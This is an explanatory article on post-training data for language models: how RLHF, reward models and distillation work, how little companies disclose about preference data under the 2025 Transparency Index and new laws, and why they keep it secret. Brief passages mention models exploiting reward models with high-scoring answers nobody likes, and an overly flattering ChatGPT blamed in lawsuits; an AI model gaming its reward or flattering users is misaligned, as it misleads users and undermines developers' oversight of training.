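# Unpublished post-training data in closed AI models, and copying a tuned model's behaviour from its answers

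## What is post-training data, and what does RLHF do with it?

A developer first trains a large language model to predict text. The developer feeds it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training is all the training that follows, meant to turn the predictor into a useful and well-behaved assistant. Post-training data is whatever the developer uses for that, including example answers, records of which of two answers people preferred, problems with known solutions, and instructions for grading.

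Companies that sell access to the strongest models rarely publish their post-training data. But outsiders can query the finished assistant, and a developer who wants something similar can collect its answers and train a cheaper model on them. How much of the assistant's behaviour the cheaper model can copy depends on what post-training added to the original.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the effect of post-training with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any post-training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Lambert compares this with the reply of Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same Llama model. Tülu treats the sentence as a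 question, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

### The InstructGPT recipe

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic way of making this change, which OpenAI used to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own.

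The contractors first wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers seldom sent plain instructions to the raw GPT-3. OpenAI then trained the model to reproduce the example answers word by word, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This uses the same mathematics as the original text prediction, but on different text. Lambert explains that developers often leave the prompt out of the calculation so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them.

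Writing example answers is slow and much harder than recognising good ones, so the next stage collected judgements. For each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Each comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and a collection of these records is called preference data.

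The records are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that any two of their contractors agreed about 73% of the time. The records also only compare answers with each other, so a contractor may have preferred the less wrong of two wrong answers.

### From comparisons to a score

The training algorithm needs a numerical score for any answer the model might write, including answers no contractor has seen. Rankings alone don't provide this, so a reward model does the scoring. To build it, OpenAI took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion weights, removed the output layer that predicts words, and trained the rest to give a single score to a prompt and answer together.

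What links scores to human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is decades older than language models. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the formula gives the probability that a judge prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that the judge prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. A gap of 3 points would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. The absolute level of a reward is therefore arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

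In training, the contractors' choices are known and the scores are not, so the algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if the contractor chose B. The larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment, which raises B's score relative to A's.

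Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the scores reflected more than the tastes of particular people. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. The contractors agreed with one another at a similar rate, so fitting their choices better would probably have gained little.

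### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage, the model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels in this stage. The whole procedure, starting with the comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

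Left to itself, the algorithm would go too far. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people behind it, and a model that does nothing but chase its scores will sooner or later find answers that score well and that nobody likes. So the objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

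Here x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. The first term is the average reward. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability of writing an answer to π_ref's, averaged over answers that π writes.

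The number β sets the price of drifting. Say an answer has a reward of 2, and the new model has become 150 times as likely to write it as the reference model was. The logarithm of 150 is about 5. At β = 0.1 the deduction is 0.5 and the answer is still well worth writing. At β = 0.5 the deduction is 2.5, which is more than the reward. A large β therefore keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to pursue the score. (The same objective implies a formula for reading a reward back out of a tuned model, for anyone who can see its probabilities and those of the reference model.)

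Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI mixed some ordinary text prediction back into the training, which reversed most of the decline.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The requests came from customers whose data had not been used in training. Contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large. Contractors who had supplied no training data made much the same choices, but all the judges came from the same two vendors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves,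 rather than to human values in general.

A less famous comparison in the same paper better shows why anyone would want the data. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. InstructGPT had the advantage of reinforcement learning, but the FLAN and T0 models also did slightly worse than a version of GPT-3 whose only extra training was on the 13,000 or so prompts with example answers. The public collections leaned towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. OpenAI knew from its own customers that those two made up about 18% of what they wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

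### What post-training contains in 2026

Post-training has since grown well beyond 40 contractors and their rankings, and it matters more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models larger.

The recipe for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute published in full in late 2024, gives an idea of the change in scale. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, says the recipe used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 problems with checkable solutions. Most of the example answers came from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

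Models have taken over much of the judging as well. In AI feedback, a model compares two answers and picks the better one, and its choice goes into the preference data in place of a person's. The method became widely known through Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The judging model is given a written principle, such as one about violence or truthfulness, and picks the answer that fits it better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's judgements are consistent but biased in the same way throughout the data. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mixture of human and model judgements they use.

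Some tasks do not need a judge, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on computer code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of a reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model in January 2025. Reinforcement learning for R1 took only about 5% as much computation as the original training in text prediction (147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million). The share has risen steeply since then. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experimental run in reinforcement learning research could take between 10,000 and 100,000 hours.

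Many prompts call for answers that are neither purely a matter of taste nor fully checkable as fact. For these, developers write rubrics, which are marking schemes for individual prompts. Lambert reproduces one with ten criteria for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are nearly mechanical (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), while others require judgement (language that stimulates curiosity). A grading model marks each attempt against the rubric, and the marks become the reward.

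For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, the training data is an environment, such as a software project with a fault, the tools to repair it and a test that shows whether the repair worked. Feedback can also arrive in the middle of a task. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had a judge model check practice runs of its Composer 2.5 model against a list of common bugs and insert a hint wherever it found one. Cursor then trained Composer to behave the same way without the hints. Like a contractor's ranking, the list of bugs shapes the model's behaviour but can't be seen in the finished product.

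Researchers disagree about how much this hidden data would help an imitator. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability from text prediction and that later training mostly teaches it a format. If so, a few thousand good answers should be enough to tune a model. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal but rejects the rest of the hypothesis. When a base model practises mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, it starts to write long chains of reasoning and then does better on a wide range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. Lambert also points to OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute. Its average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in a second version that changed the post-training but left most of the earlier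 training alone. The hypothesis looks most plausible for tone and layout, and least plausible for the reasoning and agent training on which developers now spend so much.

### Closed models, black-box access and distillation

A company keeps the weights of a closed model private, so others can use the model only through the company's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but many open-weight models are released without their training data.

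An outsider's view of a closed model is usually called black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as the ability to choose inputs, send them and analyse what comes back. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it the same way and adds that deeper access requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for access that also shows the probabilities from which the model draws its words, and "white-box" for access that allows someone to inspect the weights. They put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This separation makes sense because someone can have all of a model's weights without having any of the comparisons used to train it.

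Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term originally had a narrower sense. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes compressing large models into small ones by training the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, including those for wrong answers. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. From these ratios, the student learns which classes the teacher treats as similar.

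Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another version of the experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. The network then answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected for this, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

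Text alone gives the student much less information per word. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives 60% to "likely", 30% to "probable" and 10% to everything else. A student trained to match probabilities receives all of this at once, while one trained on the written answer sees only the word "likely". It would need many repeated answers to the same prompt to learn how close "probable" came. Lambert traces text-only distillation of language models to work by Kim and Rush in 2016, who had the teacher write one highly probable output and trained the student on it as though it were the correct answer. For the student, this is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model instead of a human contractor.

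Developers who own both the teacher and the student model still train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. For several recent systems, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, the developer trained a set of specialist teachers (more than ten for DeepSeek V4, nine for Kimi K3), then had a single student write answers and used the teachers' probabilities to correct it word by word. An outsider with black-box access to a closed model has to work from the text of its answers instead. One practical advantage of text is that any model can train on it, whichever model wrote it, while matching probabilities usually requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens.

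## How much do AI companies disclose about this data?

Outsiders would have less reason to train on a closed model's answers if its developer published the comparisons and example answers used to train it. Most developers disclose very little about this material. The best evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models.

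### The 2025 Transparency Index

The Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information, called indicators, that it discloses adequately. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, including its data, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release.

The researchers contacted 23 companies in spring 2025, and seven wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled reports on six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

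The average final score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14.

That fall of 17 points exaggerates the change. Fifty-five of the indicators were new in 2025, and only nine were unchanged. The researchers also added four companies, all of which scored badly. For the nine companies scored in both years, the published figures imply an average fall of only five or six points. IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. So the Index is weak evidence that the whole industry became more secretive within a year, but better evidence that some of the best-known companies did. Companies clearly stopped disclosing some things. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025.

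Scores also fell because fewer companies cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers wrote, partly because they used the reports to disclose information they had never published.

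No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published a version in a journal that year, but it is the same study, and its scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

### What the companies disclose about post-training

Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, and several bear on post-training. For new human-generated data, a company has to name its five largest sources, such as an in-house team or an outside vendor. A second indicator requires it to disclose the instructions it gave the people who made the data, and a third covers their pay, their protections, and any country where at least a quarter of them work. For synthetic data (data made by models), the company has to name the models and explain what the data was for. It also has to name the products it takes users' data from.

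This is a low bar. A company could meet all twelve indicators without publishing a single comparison or revealing how many it had collected.

Another indicator, "model dependencies", requires a company to name the models its own model derives from, including any teacher model used for distillation. Seven companies met this requirement, and the other six scored zero in that part of the Index.

| Company and model | Weights | Data-acquisition indicators met (of 12) | Discloses model dependencies |
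|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 12 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 11 | Yes |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 7 | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 4 | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 4 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 3 | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 2 | Yes |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 2 | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 2 | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 1 | No |
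| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | 0 | No |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 0 | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 0 | No |

OpenAI earned its one point for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which gives the score on each indicator, lists no disclosures about the sources of human-generated data, the instructions, the workers, the synthetic data or the users' data. OpenAI's document on o3 mentions "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", which the scorers judged too vague to earn a point. In 2022, OpenAI had described its InstructGPT contractors in some detail and published their instructions, which Lambert still gives as the example of such a document.

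Meta did better on users' data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the company disclosed that Llama 4's training data included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant. But it scored zero on human-generated data, instructions, workers and synthetic data.

Anthropic disclosed more kinds of data source than OpenAI did. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that Claude 4 was trained partly on data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. In that statement, Anthropic does not name the firms that supplied data or describe the work people were paid to do.

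IBM's perfect score on data acquisition is less informative than it looks. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM states that it acquired no new human-generated data for Granite. That answer earned it the points for sources, instructions and workers, since it had no instructions or workers to describe. For post-training, it used synthetic data from two versions of Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and two of its own earlier models. Any human judgements that shaped Mixtral and Phi therefore influenced Granite indirectly, and IBM never had that data to disclose. Mistral met none of the twelve indicators for its own flagship model, and Microsoft declined to take part in the Index.

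### Open weights without open data

The five companies with open-weight flagships scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three were in the bottom half of the table, with overall scores of 32 for DeepSeek, 31 for Meta and 26 for Alibaba. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the Index's authors, warns against assuming that a company which releases weights will be open about anything else.

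All three companies disclose the total size of their training data. Meta, for instance, reports about 40 trillion tokens for one version of Llama 4 and 22 trillion for another. Those figures are for text prediction, so an outsider can't learn anything about post-training from them. DeepSeek's paper on R1 does give a figure for post-training, about 800,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, but DeepSeek released the weights without the examples.

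Meta used to disclose more. Its 2023 paper on Llama 2 reported 1,418,091 comparisons from human annotators, along with the average length of the conversations and answers. Meta collected the data in weekly batches and retrained the model as they arrived. It never released the comparisons themselves. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, released in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that Meta no longer met the indicators on the instructions for creating data, the stages of training and the objective of each stage.

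In April 2026 Meta also moved away from open weights, with Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the new model matched an earlier Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computation, thanks to improvements that included "data curation". If so, the choice of data helped a good deal, but the phrase doesn't show what Meta chose. The secrecy also makes it hard to confirm or dismiss suspicions about training data. Critics had accused Meta of letting benchmark answers into Llama 4's training data, according to *Life After Llama*, a news report on Muse Spark. None of the 13 companies in the Index discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports results.

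### The preference data that is public

Some preference data is free to download. Anthropic released HH-RLHF in 2022, from its early work on a "helpful and harmless" assistant. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published several collections called HelpSteer. PRISM comes from a research project led from the University of Oxford. Other data comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Academic researchers in China led the work on UltraFeedback, the only one of these in which a model did the judging.

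| Collection | Who judged | Approximate size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowd workers | 170,000 comparisons | Training a helpful and harmless assistant |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Paid annotators | 10,000 pairs of answers | Training reward models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Paid annotators | 40,000 comparisons | Training reward models for general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks |
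| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people from 75 countries | 8,000 conversations | Studying how preferences differ between people |
| Chatbot Arena conversations (2023) | Visitors to the website | 33,000 votes (later releases are larger) | Ranking models |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts with four answers each | Providing a cheap substitute for human comparisons |

These collections are small compared with what companies gather. According to Lambert, the HelpSteer collections are the largest recent sets of human preferences released for training models. HelpSteer3-Preference is about 3% the size of the set Meta gathered for Llama 2 two years earlier, and HH-RLHF is about 12%.

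The source of the answers may be a bigger drawback than size. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because each model family has its own patterns and mistakes. HH-RLHF compares answers that Anthropic's models wrote in 2021 and 2022. These comparisons can train a reward model to prefer polite answers to rude ones, but they include no judgements about the errors a 2026 model makes in a long programming task. A developer who wants comparisons between its own model's answers (on-policy data) has to collect new ones. Lambert describes a contract worth about $500,000, with data delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one.

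The collections also serve different purposes, which limits how far a developer can pool them. Arena visitors choose their own questions and vote for whichever answer they like, without instructions. PRISM was designed to record disagreement between people, while a company training a reward model usually wants its annotators to apply one standard.

Lambert makes the stronger claim that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Whether that is true depends on how strictly one reads "fully". NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, from 2024, comes close to meeting this standard. NVIDIA released the weights, the HelpSteer2 comparisons behind its reward model, and a paper with the guidelines for annotators. But NVIDIA started from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already post-trained, and Meta has not released the preference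 data it used.

OpenAssistant is a better counterexample. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote and ranked replies for this open chatbot project, which published its results in 2023. The organisers released the rankings, the guidelines and several models trained on the data. Lambert's claim is therefore too strong if taken literally, but it does seem right about models that anyone would choose to use today.

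The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 is a more recent model with open data. Anyone can download its preference pairs, but GPT-4o, rather than people, made most of the judgements in them. Lambert says that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid the work of collecting human data. Vendors' contracts also often forbid the release of human data. Preference data can therefore be completely open while the standard used to judge it comes from a closed model such as GPT-4o, whose own preference data nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

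### Published rules for behaviour

Companies disclose much more about how they want their models to behave than about their data. Wan and colleagues found an average score of 67% on the indicators about behaviour, which include permitted and prohibited conduct and the intended style of answers. The average was 31% for data acquisition and 15% for the basic properties of the data, such as its size and mix of languages. Anthropic scored 100% on behaviour and 25% on data acquisition, and OpenAI scored 75% and 8%.

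OpenAI's main document on how its models should behave is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. It ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from a business building on the model, and the business's instructions above the user's. It also gives sample requests with better and worse replies. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. Companies usually also release a system card with a new model. The card reports safety tests and known risks, and tends to describe the training data in about a paragraph.

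None of these documents would allow an outsider to reconstruct the preference data. Suppose a specification requires answers to be helpful, accurate and suitably cautious, and a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. A direct answer with a single warning would satisfy the specification, and so would a longer one that has four warnings and recommends asking a pharmacist. A model learns which to write from thousands of choices between such answers, and those choices determine how it balances directness against warnings.

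Even the InstructGPT contractors, working from the same guidelines, disagreed in roughly a quarter of comparisons. An outsider who applied the published guidelines to the same answers would probably agree with the contractors no more often, and would first need to obtain those answers. The Model Spec's sample replies pair a better answer with a worse one, as preference records do, but they serve as illustrations, while Llama 2's training set had more than 1.4 million comparisons.

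A constitution can be closer to the data, because in Constitutional AI a model applies the written principles itself when it compares answers. Someone with the same judging model, prompts and candidate answers could produce similar comparisons, but Anthropic publishes only the principles. A statement of aims also doesn't show how far training achieved them, so an outsider who sees a model break its published rules can't tell whether the data or the training is at fault.

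### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Wan and colleagues designed their data indicators to match the template and expected the requirement to raise scores in later editions. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and penalties were due to start on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before that and more than seven months after the model went on sale in the EU.

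The form sorts data by source: public datasets, licensed material, other private datasets, web crawling, users, synthetic data, and anything else. It has no heading for post-training or preference data, so the data used in RLHF is split across several headings. Users' ratings of answers belong with user data, ratings generated by a model with synthetic data, and contractors' rankings most naturally under "other".

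OpenAI's entries are brief. The company may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent, subject to users' settings. It made synthetic data for purposes including instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. To do so, it used its own models, including GPT-5 and members of the GPT-4 family, and "specialized internal and third-party models" that it doesn't name. Under "other", OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks, and that experienced professionals helped produce examples of real office work. In the summary, OpenAI doesn't name its vendors, disclose instructions or rates of pay, or mention preference comparisons.

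OpenAI reported the amount of text by ticking the highest of three boxes, for more than 10 trillion tokens. Post-training data is too small to show in a total that large. A million preference pairs of 1,000 tokens each would come to a billion tokens, one ten-thousandth of the threshold for that box.

The law has still led to some new disclosure. OpenAI didn't say which models generated the synthetic data for o3 or which products supplied users' data, but it partly answers both questions for GPT-5.2. It doesn't name the third-party models, so readers can't tell whether they include a competitor's.

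Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (August 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is a little more specific about users. Anthropic states that it may use ratings and comments people submit through the thumbs and feedback buttons, as well as other data they have agreed to share. A thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two, but developers can train on it in much the same way. The summary therefore confirms one source of human preferences, but it doesn't disclose how many ratings Anthropic has or how much weight they carry.

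California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and which xAI is challenging in court. It requires companies to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the summary must include the sources and owners of the datasets and the number and types of data points. For labelled data, this includes the types of label, which would in principle cover preference judgements. Johnston doubts that companies take the law seriously and argues from the layout and style of Anthropic's filing that Claude wrote all of it. Style is weak evidence of authorship, and a filing written by a model could still be accurate.

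Meta says on its web page about training data that it trains mostly on unlabelled material. It says any labels might record things such as sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or "human ratings". "Human ratings" is the closest the passage comes to mentioning preference data.

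## Why do companies keep their preference data unpublished?

Developers seldom explain in public why they withhold preference data. Elon Musk's company xAI has argued in court that training data is a trade secret. Developers have also left a data supplier after a rival bought into it, which suggests they want to keep their data from competitors. Most of the other reasons are inferences by outsiders. Few of these reasons would justify withholding all of the data.

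### What a collection contract costs

It is well documented that preference data is expensive, but the claim that companies keep it unpublished for that reason is an inference. Lambert, who has commissioned human data for the AI company Hugging Face, describes the buying process. The developer first has to find a vendor, and vendors with more demand than their workers can meet favour well-known customers with large budgets. The two sides then agree on long, detailed instructions. For mathematics and programming, the developer has to book the work weeks ahead.

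Under a $500,000 contract, which Lambert calls a smaller one, the vendor delivers a batch of preference data every week for six weeks. The developer uses the early batches to correct the instructions and throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the vendor still keeps delivering batches that compare answers from a model the developer no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model. Some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal action.

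The largest developers spend far more. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google paid Scale AI about $150 million in 2024 and planned to pay $200 million in 2025. A single annotation could cost as much as $100, and at that price a $500,000 contract would buy 5,000 annotations. Mercor, a newer firm that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to make training data, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, reports that 91% of this revenue came from model developers and that Mercor paid about two-thirds of it to its contractors. These sums cover example answers, rubrics and tasks for agents as well as preference data.

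A developer that publishes its preference data can still use it, but loses its lead over rivals, who get the same data for free. Protecting that lead doesn't fully explain why companies withhold the data, because Meta gave away the weights of Llama 2, which had cost a great deal to make, but kept its 1.4 million preference comparisons unpublished.

Vendors' default terms are a more direct obstacle because they ban publication, but buyers can negotiate them. Hugging Face published No Robots, a collection of human-written examples it had commissioned, and NVIDIA published HelpSteer.

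### What rivals could learn

Preference data is also useful to competitors who never train on it. Suppose a developer orders 50,000 comparisons, half of them about spreadsheet errors made by an unreleased agent. A rival who saw the order would learn that a product was coming, where it was failing and what the developer considered a good result.

The instructions are sensitive for the same reason. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people outside a lab normally don't see them. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert recovered a copy and put it online.

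A recent leak gives some idea of how much a competitor might gain. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal guides for hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. For each prompt, the contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and criticises a set of answers. According to one guide, answers should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like.

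A competitor would learn very little from such general aims, and OpenAI's published Model Spec already warns against flattery. The detailed rules for awkward cases and the choice of prompts would probably be more useful to it. To protect sources, Cox quoted none of the prompts.

### Scale AI and Mercor

How developers treat their data suppliers is evidence that they care about secrecy. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale also worked for Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Within days, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google planned to stop using Scale. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products along with the labelling work, and Meta's rivals feared that Meta would learn their research priorities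 and plans.

OpenAI also left Scale, but its departure is weaker evidence that companies feared Meta would see their data. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, does not quote the company expressing this fear. A spokesperson said OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. Google had also been spreading its work among vendors for more than a year, though Reuters's sources said the deal led it to try to move all its key contracts. Neither report offers evidence that Meta saw a rival's data.

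OpenAI had come to rely more on vendors including Mercor. In late March 2026, hackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, popular open-source software for connecting programs to AI services, after a criminal group had planted malicious code in it. Mercor confirmed the breach. Reports that hackers had obtained clients' datasets and details of secret projects were unconfirmed, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

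Mercor's clients feared that the breach might have exposed how they select data, how they tell people to label it and how they train on it, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI kept working with Mercor while it investigated.

There is little evidence that training methods leaked. According to The Next Web, court filings and the hackers' claims list 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. Together these account for the roughly four terabytes the hackers allegedly took. Clients' training data isn't listed separately, although the code or the database could contain labelling rules. The clearest risk was to the more than 40,000 contractors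 and others whose names and Social Security numbers may have been in the files.

The breach also did not ruin Mercor. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that the firm was in talks with investors at twice its October 2025 valuation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still listed as customers. Either these customers thought the damage was limited or they had no better supplier.

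### Users, annotators and lawsuits

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold preference data that comes from users' chats, whether or not it is the companies' actual motive. The contractors in Cox's report could see whole conversations, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT and where in the world the user might live. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, but it acknowledges that the filter misses some. Contractors can report the details they notice, but once OpenAI had published a conversation, nobody could take it back. This concern doesn't apply to prompts that contractors write themselves.

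Confidentiality also extends to the people who write the data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature about Mercor's contractors, follows a former journalist it calls Katya. To get the job, Katya had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on the project were writing prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Managers spoke only of "the client" and never told Katya whose model it was. Most of the workers in the feature asked for false names because they feared retaliation.

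Hiding the client's name protects its plans but also makes it hard to hold the client responsible for working conditions. A class-action suit described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. It also alleges that Mercor trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

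Legal exposure is another likely reason for secrecy, although this is an inference. If a dataset contained other companies' material, publishing it would help the owners find it. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT for contributing to users' suicides, and they would want any records of raters rewarding flattery. Publication could also be embarrassing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that contractors on ChatGPT projects lost their places for using AI to complete evaluation tasks, against the rules. Outsiders can't check how many judgements sold as human came from a model.

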